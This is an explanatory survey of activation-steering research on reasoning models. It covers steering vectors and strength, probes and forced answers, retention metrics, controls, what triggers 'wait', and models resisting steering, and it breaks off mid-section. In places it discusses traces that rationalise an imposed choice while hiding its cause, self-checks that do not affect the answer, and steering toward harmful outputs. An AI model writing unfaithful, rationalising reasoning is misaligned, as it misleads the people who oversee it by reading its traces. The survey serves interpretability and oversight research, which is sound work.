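# Backtracking and self-correction in steered reasoning models

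## What does it mean to steer a reasoning model, and what counts as going back?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, called its trace, before it gives a final answer. Activation steering changes the model's behavior without retraining it or rewording its instructions. While the model runs, a researcher adds a chosen vector to its internal activations to push it toward some option, preference or attitude, called the inclination. Sometimes the push has a lasting effect, and sometimes it has none. Sometimes the trace begins by leaning toward the imposed option, but then the word "wait" appears, the model goes over the question again, and it ends at the choice it would have made without steering.

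If reasoning models tend to undo steering in their traces, then steering is a weak way to control them, and the reasoning in the trace helps determine the answer. If they tend to justify whatever the steering imposed, readers get a fluent account of a decision that leaves out its actual cause. Many steering experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because they record only the model's final answer.

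### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far:

p(next token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

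A reasoning model works the same way. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, write its output as a trace R between two thinking markers, followed by an answer A. By the time the model writes A, the whole of R is part of what A depends on. A stray sentence near the start can therefore colour everything after it, and a later sentence can counteract it. The model deletes nothing. Backtracking, a visible turn at which it questions or abandons its current line, is simply more text, and every later token depends on both the abandoned line and the correction. (What makes a model write "wait" in the first place is a separate question.)

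The model represents each token position with a long list of numbers, a vector h. Each layer computes an update from h and adds it to h. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation passed between layers. After the last layer, the model converts it into next-token probabilities. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, so a token in the answer can depend on a sentence hundreds of tokens back.

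### The vector and the edit

To find a direction to push in, a researcher collects two sets of examples, A and B, that differ in the matter of interest, runs the model on both, and records h at one layer and one token position. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the standard example, in which A holds harmful prompts and B holds harmless ones. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Set A held requests after which the model called a tool, set B held requests after which it did not, and they took h just before the first token of the trace. Their v therefore points from the states that precede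 no call toward the states that precede one.

The edit itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward A and a negative α pushes toward B. The model's weights don't change, and the remaining layers process h′ like any other input.

The value of α means little by itself, because the relative size of the push also depends on the lengths of v and h. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in most settings, but 10, 20 and 30 for one model on one benchmark, where the activations were much larger. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) recommends instead reporting the length of the added vector divided by the average length of h at that layer. In a Qwen model compressed to four-bit numbers, strengths of 40 to 60 gave ratios of only 0.09 to 0.14, and the highest ratio matches a strength of about 7 in an uncompressed model. A flip rate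 (the share of cases in which steering changes the final choice) reported at α = 12 therefore cannot be compared across models without the ratio.

Researchers also choose which tokens to edit, and their choices vary a great deal. *Rule vs. Consequence* edits only the last token of the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout both the prompt and the model's output. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did not edit the prompt but edited every token after it, including the answer.

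Trace steering applies the edit only while the model writes its chain of thought, and answer steering applies it only while the model writes the final answer. This timing matters for judging whether a model has gone back. If the trace returns to the original option but the edit is still active when the answer begins, the edit can still bias the final choice. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of their effect may come from biasing the answer tokens directly, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. Even after trace steering stops, the words already written can still influence the answer, and so can their stored internal states, which later tokens attend to unless the experimenter recomputes them from the bare text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these influences by keeping the original trace, removing it, regenerating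 it under steering, or reusing a steered trace with the steering off. The four arrangements gave very different results.

### When the push is too strong

Steering has a cost at any strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived it for a simplified model. They tracked cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and found that for small α it rises as

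ΔCE ≈ cα²

where c is proportional to a variance and so cannot be negative. There is no term in plain α, so a small push in either direction never improves overall prediction. Their experiments on eleven language models showed the same U-shape around zero.

At the other extreme, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when αv is much larger than h, the output no longer depends on the prompt. A transformer rescales its vector before converting it into token probabilities, so the rescaled result is then practically v alone. With a vector for "joy" and α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" regardless of the question.

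Well before that point, increasing the steering strength can reduce the intended effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered models toward harmful answers. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose over the lower strengths they tried, then fell at higher ones as the output degenerated. Cox and colleagues had to stop most of their sweeps early because they could no longer extract an answer from the text at high strengths. A model can go back to an earlier choice only at intermediate strengths, where steering is strong enough to influence the reasoning trace but weak enough that the output still depends on the question.

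### Five ways a steered run can end

Suppose a model is steered toward one option on a prompt where it would usually pick another without steering. Classifying the runs requires measuring which option the model leans toward early in the reasoning trace and again at the end, and reading the text in between.

| Outcome | Leaning early in the trace | Final choice | What the trace looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
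| No effect | Unsteered option | Unsteered option | Much as it would without steering |
| Lasting flip | Steered option | Steered option | Often argues for the steered option |
| Visible reversion | Steered option | Unsteered option | Contains a turn, often marked by "wait" |
| Silent reversion | Steered option | Unsteered option | Changes course with no marked turn |
| Breakdown | Unreadable or erratic | None, or close to chance | Incoherent |

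A run that leans the unsteered way early on and ends at the steered option belongs with the lasting flips, as a late one.

A flip rate depends only on the final choice. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B toward calling a tool at α = 12, its choice flipped in 62 of 100 held-out cases on one benchmark. In each of the other 38, the vector may have had no effect, or it may have tilted the model toward calling before the reasoning reversed that, and the final action is the same either way. In one of their examples, a user asks for the weather in Quintana Roo, and the unsteered model calls the weather tool. When steered against calling, the model writes a much longer trace, with a "but wait" over whether a Mexican state counts as a city, and then makes the same call. The model may have reverted, as the trace suggests, or the steering may have lengthened the trace without changing which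 choice the model leaned toward. Distinguishing the two requires an early reading of that leaning.

The word "wait" does not show whether the model is returning to its original choice or moving toward the one imposed by steering, either. In another of their examples, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, the model answers that it cannot play music. When it is steered toward a tool call, its reasoning includes the same mismatch, followed by a "wait" and speculation about what the user might want, and it ends by setting the volume to 100. Here the backtracking leads to the imposed choice and helps justify it. Reasoning that justifies an imposed choice is rationalisation, and it can contain as many second thoughts as a real correction.

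Silent reversion is harder to document, but there is good reason to keep it as a category. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal leanings of two large unsteered reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with visible turns in their text. Over whole responses, the two were related. On general-knowledge questions, turns were about twice as frequent per step in DeepSeek-R1 traces that were not confident throughout as in those that were (0.045 against 0.020). At the level of individual steps, the relationship was inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider in the ten steps after an internal shift on those same questions, but not on harder science questions, and in GPT-OSS the turns seemed to come before the shifts. The results also varied with the choice of window and threshold. If leanings can shift without a nearby turn in unsteered traces, they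 probably can in steered traces too.

### Reading a leaning before the trace ends

The most direct method is to force an early answer. The experimenter cuts the trace after some sentence, inserts the marker that ends the thinking, adds the first words of an answer, and lets the model finish. This is a form of prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's output. Datta and colleagues did this after every sentence, producing a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer given before any reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues measured the model's probabilities for the four option letters, which show how strongly it leaned toward each option at each cut.

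The alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activation h and computes a weighted sum w·h + b, which a fixed function turns into a probability. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate probes for different layers and positions, from just before the trace to its end. Before the first token of reasoning, their best probes predicted the tool decision with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score dipped about 5% of the way through the trace and recovered later. Boppana and colleagues, by contrast, found that linear probes performed close to chance, and succeeded only with a probe that pools activations over many positions. The tasks differ enough to explain this, since a yes-or-no decision is easier to read at fixed positions than a four-way answer is at arbitrary ones. Still, a probe has to be shown to work at the exact position where it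 will be used, and the dip occurs where an early reading would be most useful.

Steering gives probes a further problem, and it is plain arithmetic. On an edited activation the probe computes

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

If the probe direction w and the steering vector v point in similar directions, as they will when both come from the same contrast between examples, adding αv raises the probe's score by α(w·v) even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed, so the probe partly measures the edit itself. Forced answers avoid this problem, but if the edit stays on while the model writes the forced answer, the reading includes some steering of the answer itself. The edit should be either on for both the early and final readings or off for both.

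A forced answer may also be one the model had not formed before it was asked. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) used two different wordings to ask for an answer at the same point in the same trace. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time near the end. They also examined 134 cases in which repeated readings had agreed on a wrong answer. Annotators judged that the model had settled on the wrong value in about a quarter of these cases and had not converged on anything in 57%. An early reading is therefore a useful estimate of what the model would answer if stopped there, but it does not establish that the model already believes that answer.

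Unsteered traces also change course often. In 1,500 traces on mathematics problems, Mo and colleagues found 736 in which the answer stayed the same over successive readings but was later abandoned, and 84% of those ended correct. Datta and colleagues counted brief flips, in which the forced answer changes for at most three sentences and then changes back. Qwen3-4B averaged two per trace on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 on numerical ones. When they counted a new answer only if it persisted for several sentences, the average number of switches on the numerical questions fell from 7.15 to 1.64. A steered run whose forced answer is "B" at one reading and "A" at the end may show only the kind of brief flip that also occurs without steering.

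The timing of the early reading is therefore a compromise. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, describe a sharp transition from passing guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step and well before the trace ends. A reading taken long before that transition may record only a passing guess, while one taken after it may miss a leaning that the trace has already reversed. It seems sensible to take several readings at positions fixed in advance. These positions also need a common scale, such as token count or fraction of the trace, because steering changes trace length. In the 62 flipped cases above, traces averaged 735 tokens with steering and 420 without, so 100 tokens is a different fraction of the average trace in each condition.

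### Retention

With early and final readings from both steered and unsteered runs, one number can express how much of the push survives:

retention = (steered − unsteered probability at the end) / (steered − unsteered probability early in the trace)

Both differences are in the probability that the model picks the option the steering pushes toward. Suppose that without steering, a model picks option A 20% of the time, both when forced to answer early and at the end. With steering toward A, it picks A 80% of the time early and 35% at the end. The early effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points and the final effect is 35 − 20 = 15. Retention is therefore 15/60, or 25%, meaning that three quarters of the early effect has disappeared by the final answer.

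Retention of 100% means that the whole early effect lasts, and 0% means that the steered and unsteered models end in the same place. Retention can exceed 100% if the trace amplifies the early effect, and it is negative if the model overcorrects and ends further from A than it would have without steering.

The subtraction matters at both the start and the end. If we change one figure in the invented example, so that the unsteered model also starts out favouring A, at 60%, and drops to 20% by the end, the steered model still falls from 80% to 35%, but retention is now 15/20, or 75%. Most of that fall is ordinary reconsideration that would have happened without steering.

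Retention reflects only the net change across runs, so it should not be read as the share of runs that revert. In the first example, 45 runs in 100 might have switched away from A with none switching to it, or 60 might have switched away while 15 others switched to it. Only tracking individual runs can distinguish these cases. The ratio is also useless when the early effect is small, because there is little to undo and dividing by a difference of two or three points mostly magnifies noise.

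### What a claim of reversion needs

The first requirement is repeated sampling. A single steered trace that says "wait" and returns to the original answer is weak evidence, because unsteered traces often do something similar. If each of the four percentages in the first invented example came from 100 independent runs, the 95% interval around a retention of 25% would run from about 4% to 46%. With 1,000 runs each, it would narrow to roughly 18% to 32%. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this randomness by using greedy decoding, with a run at α = 0 as the control, so any difference between two outputs must come from α. This works well for showing that the edit had an effect, but it yields only one path per prompt, which is not enough to estimate the probability of choosing A.

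Retention subtracts baseline values, which come from unsteered runs on the same prompts, measured at the same points. These runs also guard against a selection effect. If an experimenter picks prompts on which the model declined to call a tool in a single sampled run, some will be prompts on which the model is about as likely to call the tool as not. A second unsteered run would give a different result on a few of these, and without a baseline, the flip rate would wrongly attribute those changes to the steering vector.

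Any disturbance of the same size might also have produced the same effect. A random-vector control tests this by adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. Cox and colleagues ran one on five ordinary instruction-tuned models with two-option questions, and found that random vectors flipped answers too, at rates that levelled off near 50% as the strength grew. Their explanation is that a badly disturbed model ends up guessing, and a guess between two options differs from the original answer half the time. If the invented example had two options, guessing alone would raise A from 20% to 50% in the early reading, so half of the 60-point effect could be unrelated to A. If the trace later stabilized, the model would have recovered from a general disturbance rather than resisted a push toward A.

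At moderate strengths, the control results look better. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares difference-in-means vectors with three controls: random vectors of equal length, to rule out size as the explanation; vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, to rule out the extraction procedure; and vectors matched for how much they disrupt output on unrelated prompts, to rule out general disruption. The real vectors moved behaviour by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, while all three controls stayed near zero.

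Multiple-choice formats need one more check, because steering toward the letter "A" can look like steering toward the content of option A. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering with five random vectors under several ways of labelling the answers. The average effect was large with the original lettering and about zero when the letters were reversed, as expected if much of the steering acted on the letter. Cox and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling which answer got which letter and building their vector from the content of the answers.

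A random direction may also be too weak a baseline. Cox and colleagues found their larger models especially robust to steering in arbitrary directions, so in those models a vector could outperform a random one without being specific to the decision it was built for. A fairer control is a real direction for an unrelated decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested a true-versus-false direction taken from a logic task, with activations of similar size, and it flipped no tool decisions in any model or benchmark. That result also partly addresses the concern about near ties, since chance reversals between runs should have appeared in this test too.

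## What makes a reasoning model write "wait"?

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in the training of its reasoning model R1. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. As training went on, the model used "wait" and similar words several times more often, which prompted reports that it was learning to re-examine its own steps.

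Models usually learn to write "wait" from existing reasoning traces rather than through reinforcement learning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models (language models before any training in chat or long reasoning) that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% correct while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In contrast, 13 of 14 models that started without the word began using it after fine-tuning on existing reasoning traces.

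Once a model uses "wait", reinforcement learning can still make the word more common or remove it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, the rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait", then trained it for 400 steps with rewards for correct answers. The rate fell from 7.52 per thousand tokens to zero, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. This shows that a model can get much better at mathematics without writing "wait", though it may still reconsider without using the word.

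Most of the evidence about model internals comes from R1 distills, smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. The 32B Qwen distill writes "wait" 3.25 times per thousand tokens, while its base model writes it fewer than 0.01 times. The training data explains why a distill writes "wait" so often, but not why the word appears at one point in a trace rather than another.

### Turning backtracking up and down

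In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the activations that controls backtracking. They collected reasoning traces on 500 tasks, from formal logic to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label each stretch of text by its function, such as backtracking.

For each layer, they averaged the activations over the stretches labelled as backtracking, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They then rescaled the resulting vector to the length of a typical activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector just before a backtracking stretch would change the model's next-token predictions. The best layers were in the middle of the network.

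On 50 new tasks, adding the vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced backtracking in all three steered distills (Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B). An experimenter can therefore make a model backtrack without giving it a reason to. The result is weaker evidence about what triggers backtracking in an ordinary trace, because the averages used to compute the vector included tokens from inside the backtracking sentences. The vector may partly encode the state of a model that is already writing such a sentence.

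### An older signal with a new use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* by taking activations from earlier in the text. They generated traces with the Llama 8B distill and had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences. The best vectors came from about 13 to 8 tokens before such a sentence, usually at the start of the previous sentence, when the model hasn't yet written "wait".

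They also ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the distill, and built a second vector from its activations at the same positions. Adding this base-model vector to the distill at layer 10 made it write many more backtracking words. Neither this vector nor the distill's own vector had that effect on the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

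The distilled model's later layers must turn the vector's signal into the word "wait", which the base model's later layers don't do. Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector, taken from layer 10 of the base model, directly raises the probability of the token "wait". They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favours, and found that the vector did not favour "wait" or "but".

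So the base model already represents something about text that comes before a change of course, and fine-tuning connects that representation to backtracking. Nobody has established what it represents. In an Alignment Forum summary, Ward, Lin and colleagues report that they tried to interpret it as uncertainty and got inconclusive results. The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It was active across much of the text, including where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. They guess that it is one of several inputs that together trigger backtracking, which would also explain why adding small amounts of the vector had little effect.

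### Noise also produces "wait"

Ward and colleagues compared their backtracking vector with other interventions on the distilled model: adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activations, and adding a deduction vector, a problem-restating vector, or random Gaussian noise. The backtracking vector increased the share of "wait" in the output by far the most. Noise also increased it, and the noisy text stayed coherent. The paper calls the effect of noise non-trivial, while the Alignment Forum summary calls it slight. The effect was measured in a single 8B model, and the observation about coherence is anecdotal.

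Even a small effect matters here, because every steering vector is also a disturbance. Suppose a researcher steers a model toward option A, and the model leans toward A in its trace, then writes "wait" and returns to option B. The disturbance may have triggered the word directly, with no error in the text. It may also have damaged a calculation, leading the model to correct a real mistake unrelated to the push toward A. The reversal alone therefore doesn't show that the model detected a problem with A.

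A random-vector control separates the first reading from the other two, at least on average. If random vectors produce as many "waits", the word is not evidence of a response to A. Telling a damaged calculation from a false alarm requires checking whether the step before the "wait" was wrong. The same caution applies when a model steered off topic starts its answer over.

### What the model is doing just before the word

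Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, took the same Llama 8B distill and examined the token position immediately before "wait". They trained a crosscoder, a small network that rewrites the activations of two models (here the distill and its base) as combinations of features from a shared dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features. For each feature j, they estimated

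m_j = P(wait) − P(wait with feature j set to zero)

and averaged the result over 620 partial traces that stopped just before the first "wait". A positive value means that the feature promotes the word, and a negative value means that it suppresses it. They kept the 50 features at each extreme.

The features that promote "wait" mostly fired on "wait" and "But" in passages of backtracking. The suppressing features were more varied, and many fired where the model restarted or finished its reasoning. More of the suppressing features than of the promoting ones were specific to the distilled model. Reasoning training seems to have added features that suppress "wait" as well as features that promote it, so a "wait" could come from either stronger promotion or weaker suppression.

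Steering with single features produced very different continuations. On a prompt asking for three primes that add up to 100, one suppressing feature sent the model back to the beginning of the problem, another produced loops of "I don't know", and a third produced stray recollections about the news. One promoting feature had roughly the opposite effect to its label. A strong positive push made the model settle on its answer and end the trace, while a negative push made it write "Wait a second, hold on" and look for another solution. Pushing many of the other promoting features filled the output with repetitions of "wait".

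All of these continuations come from one prompt, so they show what can happen but not how often. Troitskii and colleagues also steered four features over the first 100 tokens on 100 mathematics problems. Steering lengthened the median trace by 21% to 45%, but accuracy stayed near the unsteered 81% for the three suppressing features and dropped to 61% for the promoting one.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

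*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a trigger. The researchers studied what happens right after an answer proposal, a sentence in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They tested OLMo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and the 32B Qwen distill of R1 on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used a language model to identify the proposals, with an average precision of 0.89 against their own labels.

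When the models reconsidered an answer, they usually proposed the same one again. They made about eight proposals per run on average, but about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer. Runs with several answers were longer, but those with only one still averaged 4.7 to 8.6 proposals, depending on the model. More than half of the proposals in the middle of a trace were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", compared with at most about 2% of the final ones.

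Cheng and colleagues suspected that whether the model stops depends on an internal sense of confidence. To find it, they paused the trace after each proposal and appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They computed an expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. They then split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 from each half, and recorded the activations at the last token of the appended text. The confidence direction is the difference between the average activations of the high and low groups.

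They then returned to the original trace, without the appended sentence, and added the direction only at the last token of the proposal. They used a strength of 1, meaning the added vector was as long as the average activation. The test set had 500 proposals, half final and half from the middle of a trace.

| | OLMo 3 32B | Qwen 3 32B | R1 Distill Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with one distinct answer | 84.4% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
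| Mean proposals per run, all runs | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Change in backtracking probability, confidence added | −0.224 | −0.222 | −0.341 |
| Change in backtracking probability, confidence subtracted | +0.361 | +0.423 | +0.403 |
| Recovery from a wrong proposal, unsteered | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| Recovery, confidence added | 11% | 15% | 14% |
| Recovery, confidence subtracted | 18% | 18% | 19% |

The drops look smaller than the rises partly because the final proposals had little backtracking to remove. Adding confidence on mid-trace proposals alone lowered the probability of backtracking by 0.37 in OLMo and Qwen and by 0.52 in the distill.

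Disturbance alone can't easily explain this, because adding confidence lowered the rate of "wait", whereas noise raised it in Ward and colleagues' experiment. Subtracting confidence raised the rate, and some of that rise could still come from disturbance. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the direction only encoded how late in the trace a proposal came. When they matched the high and low groups for position, the new direction kept 89% of the effect.

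A commitment direction, built for comparison from the difference between final and mid-trace proposals, changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did but barely changed the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular. Under the logit lens, OLMo's confidence direction ran from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless", while the commitment direction ran from connectives such as "However" to the start of the marker that ends the thinking. Models therefore seem to have at least two separate processes that can lead them to write "wait", one involving something like doubt and another more closely tied to whether they continue or stop thinking.

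The wording of the trace affected backtracking less than the activation did. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote a mid-trace proposal in confident language, the probability of backtracking hardly changed in OLMo and Qwen and fell by 6 points in the distill. Steering the activation at a single token lowered it by 48 to 71 points. A trace can sound confident just before the model backtracks, so a reader who predicts backtracking from the tone of a sentence will often be wrong.

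It is less clear how much the models use this direction without steering. In OLMo and Qwen, activations further along it were more likely to come from a final proposal (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the distill the correlation was zero, but the direction still tracked the probability of a backtracking word. High confidence also isn't the only thing that can stop a trace, since in some traces the model settled for an answer because it had spent so long on the problem.

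These results suggest that steering a model toward a choice can also change how often it writes "wait". If the model was more confident about A in the examples used to build a vector for option A against option B, the vector will have a component along the confidence direction. Steering toward A will then suppress "wait" and steering toward B will encourage it, whatever the merits of either option. Experimenters can check for this by measuring the overlap between the choice vector and the confidence direction before interpreting the backtracking.

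### What suppressing backtracking costs

If "wait" usually corrected errors, suppressing it should greatly reduce accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tested this by steering every token after a proposal. At the best strength for each model, adding confidence after a mid-trace proposal removed about 1,300 tokens and four further proposals on average, while subtracting confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Overall accuracy barely changed in most cases.

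The damage should be easiest to see where the model had proposed a wrong answer that it could correct. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals on problems where the same model had reached the right answer, in that run or another. Without steering, 121 of 744 continuations across the three models (16%) ended at the right answer, compared with 97 (13%) with added confidence and 136 (18%) with less confidence. Each proposal supplied four continuations, so the samples are not fully independent, but the results moved in the same direction for all three models.

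Adding confidence also kept the model from abandoning some correct answers. On problems the model sometimes got wrong, 58 of 652 continuations from a correct proposal ended at a wrong answer without steering, compared with 45 with added confidence. Adding confidence prevented about as many mistakes as corrections, so overall accuracy barely changed.

The unsteered figure may be more important. Even on problems they could solve, the models recovered from a wrong proposal only about one time in six, and 72% to 80% of continuations ended at the answer just proposed. These proposals were the models' own mistakes, not options imposed by steering, so the rate does not apply directly to steered models. Still, ordinary backtracking corrects errors so rarely that a claim of frequent reversion under steering seems to need evidence.

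Steering from the first token was riskier. A strength of 0.1 shortened traces by 8% to 20%, and OLMo's score on a competition mathematics exam fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, though with only 30 problems, the interval around that drop includes zero. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy. That fits the idea that early turns matter more than those made after the model has an answer.

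### Checks that change nothing

*Oops, Wait* (2026) draws a similar distinction using the model's answer probabilities. In many traces, the probability of the final answer jumps at some point. The paper calls a "wait" before the jump a rethink, because it extends or reconsiders the reasoning, and a "wait" after it a recall, because the model usually has its solution and is double-checking. *Reflection Steering* (2026) reduced reflection with an activation edit and cut thinking tokens by 16.9% on average. Performance stayed largely intact, so many of the checks it removed were probably recalls.

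Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the contribution of each step directly. They altered the numbers in a step, forced an answer at that point, and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps also altered. The score is the average size of the two changes:

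TTS = ½(|change with intact context| + |change with altered context|)

The second measurement matters because a useful step can look useless when the earlier text already contains the same information. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering the numbers changed the answer's probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On a standard mathematics benchmark, over 30% of steps were decorative in the large open model Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 60% were in the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

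Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In some cases, the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the model's self-check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and applied it to the ignored checks. At the best layer, the model then reached the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

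A low score means that a check appearing in the text is weak evidence that the check produced the answer. The check can still be useful, since a person who re-adds a column of figures and gets the same total has more reason to trust it.

One of their controls is directly relevant to reversion. They inserted an altered step that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, then steered the model to disregard that step. Their vector restored the correct answer in 35% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, while random vectors of the same length did so in 21% to 77%. Both ranges come from the best layer in each case, which inflates them, but the results suggest that a disturbance can return a model to its earlier answer without the model detecting the error.

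### Counting "wait"

Many experiments measure reflection by searching for keywords, which is less reliable than it looks. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) took 541 places where a keyword search had found reflection or a change of strategy in traces from the 1.5B Qwen distill. They had the model continue ten times from the text just before each place. The behaviour never reappeared in 54% of cases, and it reappeared at least eight times out of ten in only 6.7%. The average rate was about one in six.

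Zhuang and colleagues conclude that most keyword matches are not genuine reflection. Their data don't fully support this, because a model can genuinely reconsider even when it was unlikely to. The data do show that chance plays a large part in where these words appear. In some traces, though, the word is highly likely. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined the 100 responses with the most "waits" in a set of about 6,000 and found that the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred.

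Zhuang and colleagues rebuilt their reflection vector from only the 36 stable places and subtracted it during generation, which raised accuracy from 42.6% with the unfiltered vector to 49.6%. Vectors from equally small random subsets gave no improvement. Much of the benefit of less reflection probably came from more traces finishing in time, because the model had only 1,024 tokens per problem in this test and scored 18.2% without steering.

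Steering can make keyword counts less accurate. Ward and colleagues compared a search for "wait" with GPT-4o's labels on the same sentences. GPT-4o labeled 63% of the matches as backtracking in unsteered traces, but only 48% at the highest steering strength. When the researchers read matches themselves, they accepted about 83%, and some of the disagreement came from GPT-4o labeling backtracking as uncertainty. The keyword search may therefore be more accurate than the first comparison suggests, and GPT-4o's labels less accurate.

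Kou and colleagues found a more serious failure of the same kind. A panel of annotators labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning, and the estimated rate of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. On the same sentences, one language-model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's results agreed with the annotators'. The sample is small, but using only the first judge would have reversed the reported trend.

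### From "wait" to reversion

The word "wait" does carry some information about errors. Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic mistake inserted, and had OLMo-3 continue from both versions. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of cases with the mistake and 19.9% of cases without it. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The training made the model better at flagging errors but also more likely to raise false alarms.

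The chance that a "wait" follows a mistake depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose that one step in twenty is wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, about 37 of the 50 wrong ones and 241 of the 950 right ones lead to a "wait", so only 13% of the "waits" follow a mistake. These rates of "wait" come from inserted arithmetic errors. A push toward an option or a preference may be much harder for a model to flag, since it doesn't have to make any single line of the text wrong.

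A "wait" in a steered trace is a reason to measure the model's leaning before and after it. The word alone doesn't establish a reversion, since it can also introduce an argument for the steered option.

A model can also reverse itself without writing "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through a series of internal states without writing words. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps, then another led for at least three, and the model finished on the second. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of these reversals, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model was more accurate in cases with a reversal than in those without.

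## Can a model return to its task while the steering continues?

Reasoning models write "wait" so often that the word is a poor sign of a response to steering. Such a response is easier to isolate in models that almost never start an answer over. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five ordinary chat models simple questions and steered them toward unrelated topics throughout each answer. The largest model sometimes began an off-topic answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and went back to the question. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the model recovers on its own while the steering continues.

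### Steering toward an unrelated topic

The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, none trained to write long chains of thought. They answered 38 questions that required everyday or school-level explanations, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92 out of 100.

The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles the crosscoder that Troitskii and colleagues trained, but it works on a single model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

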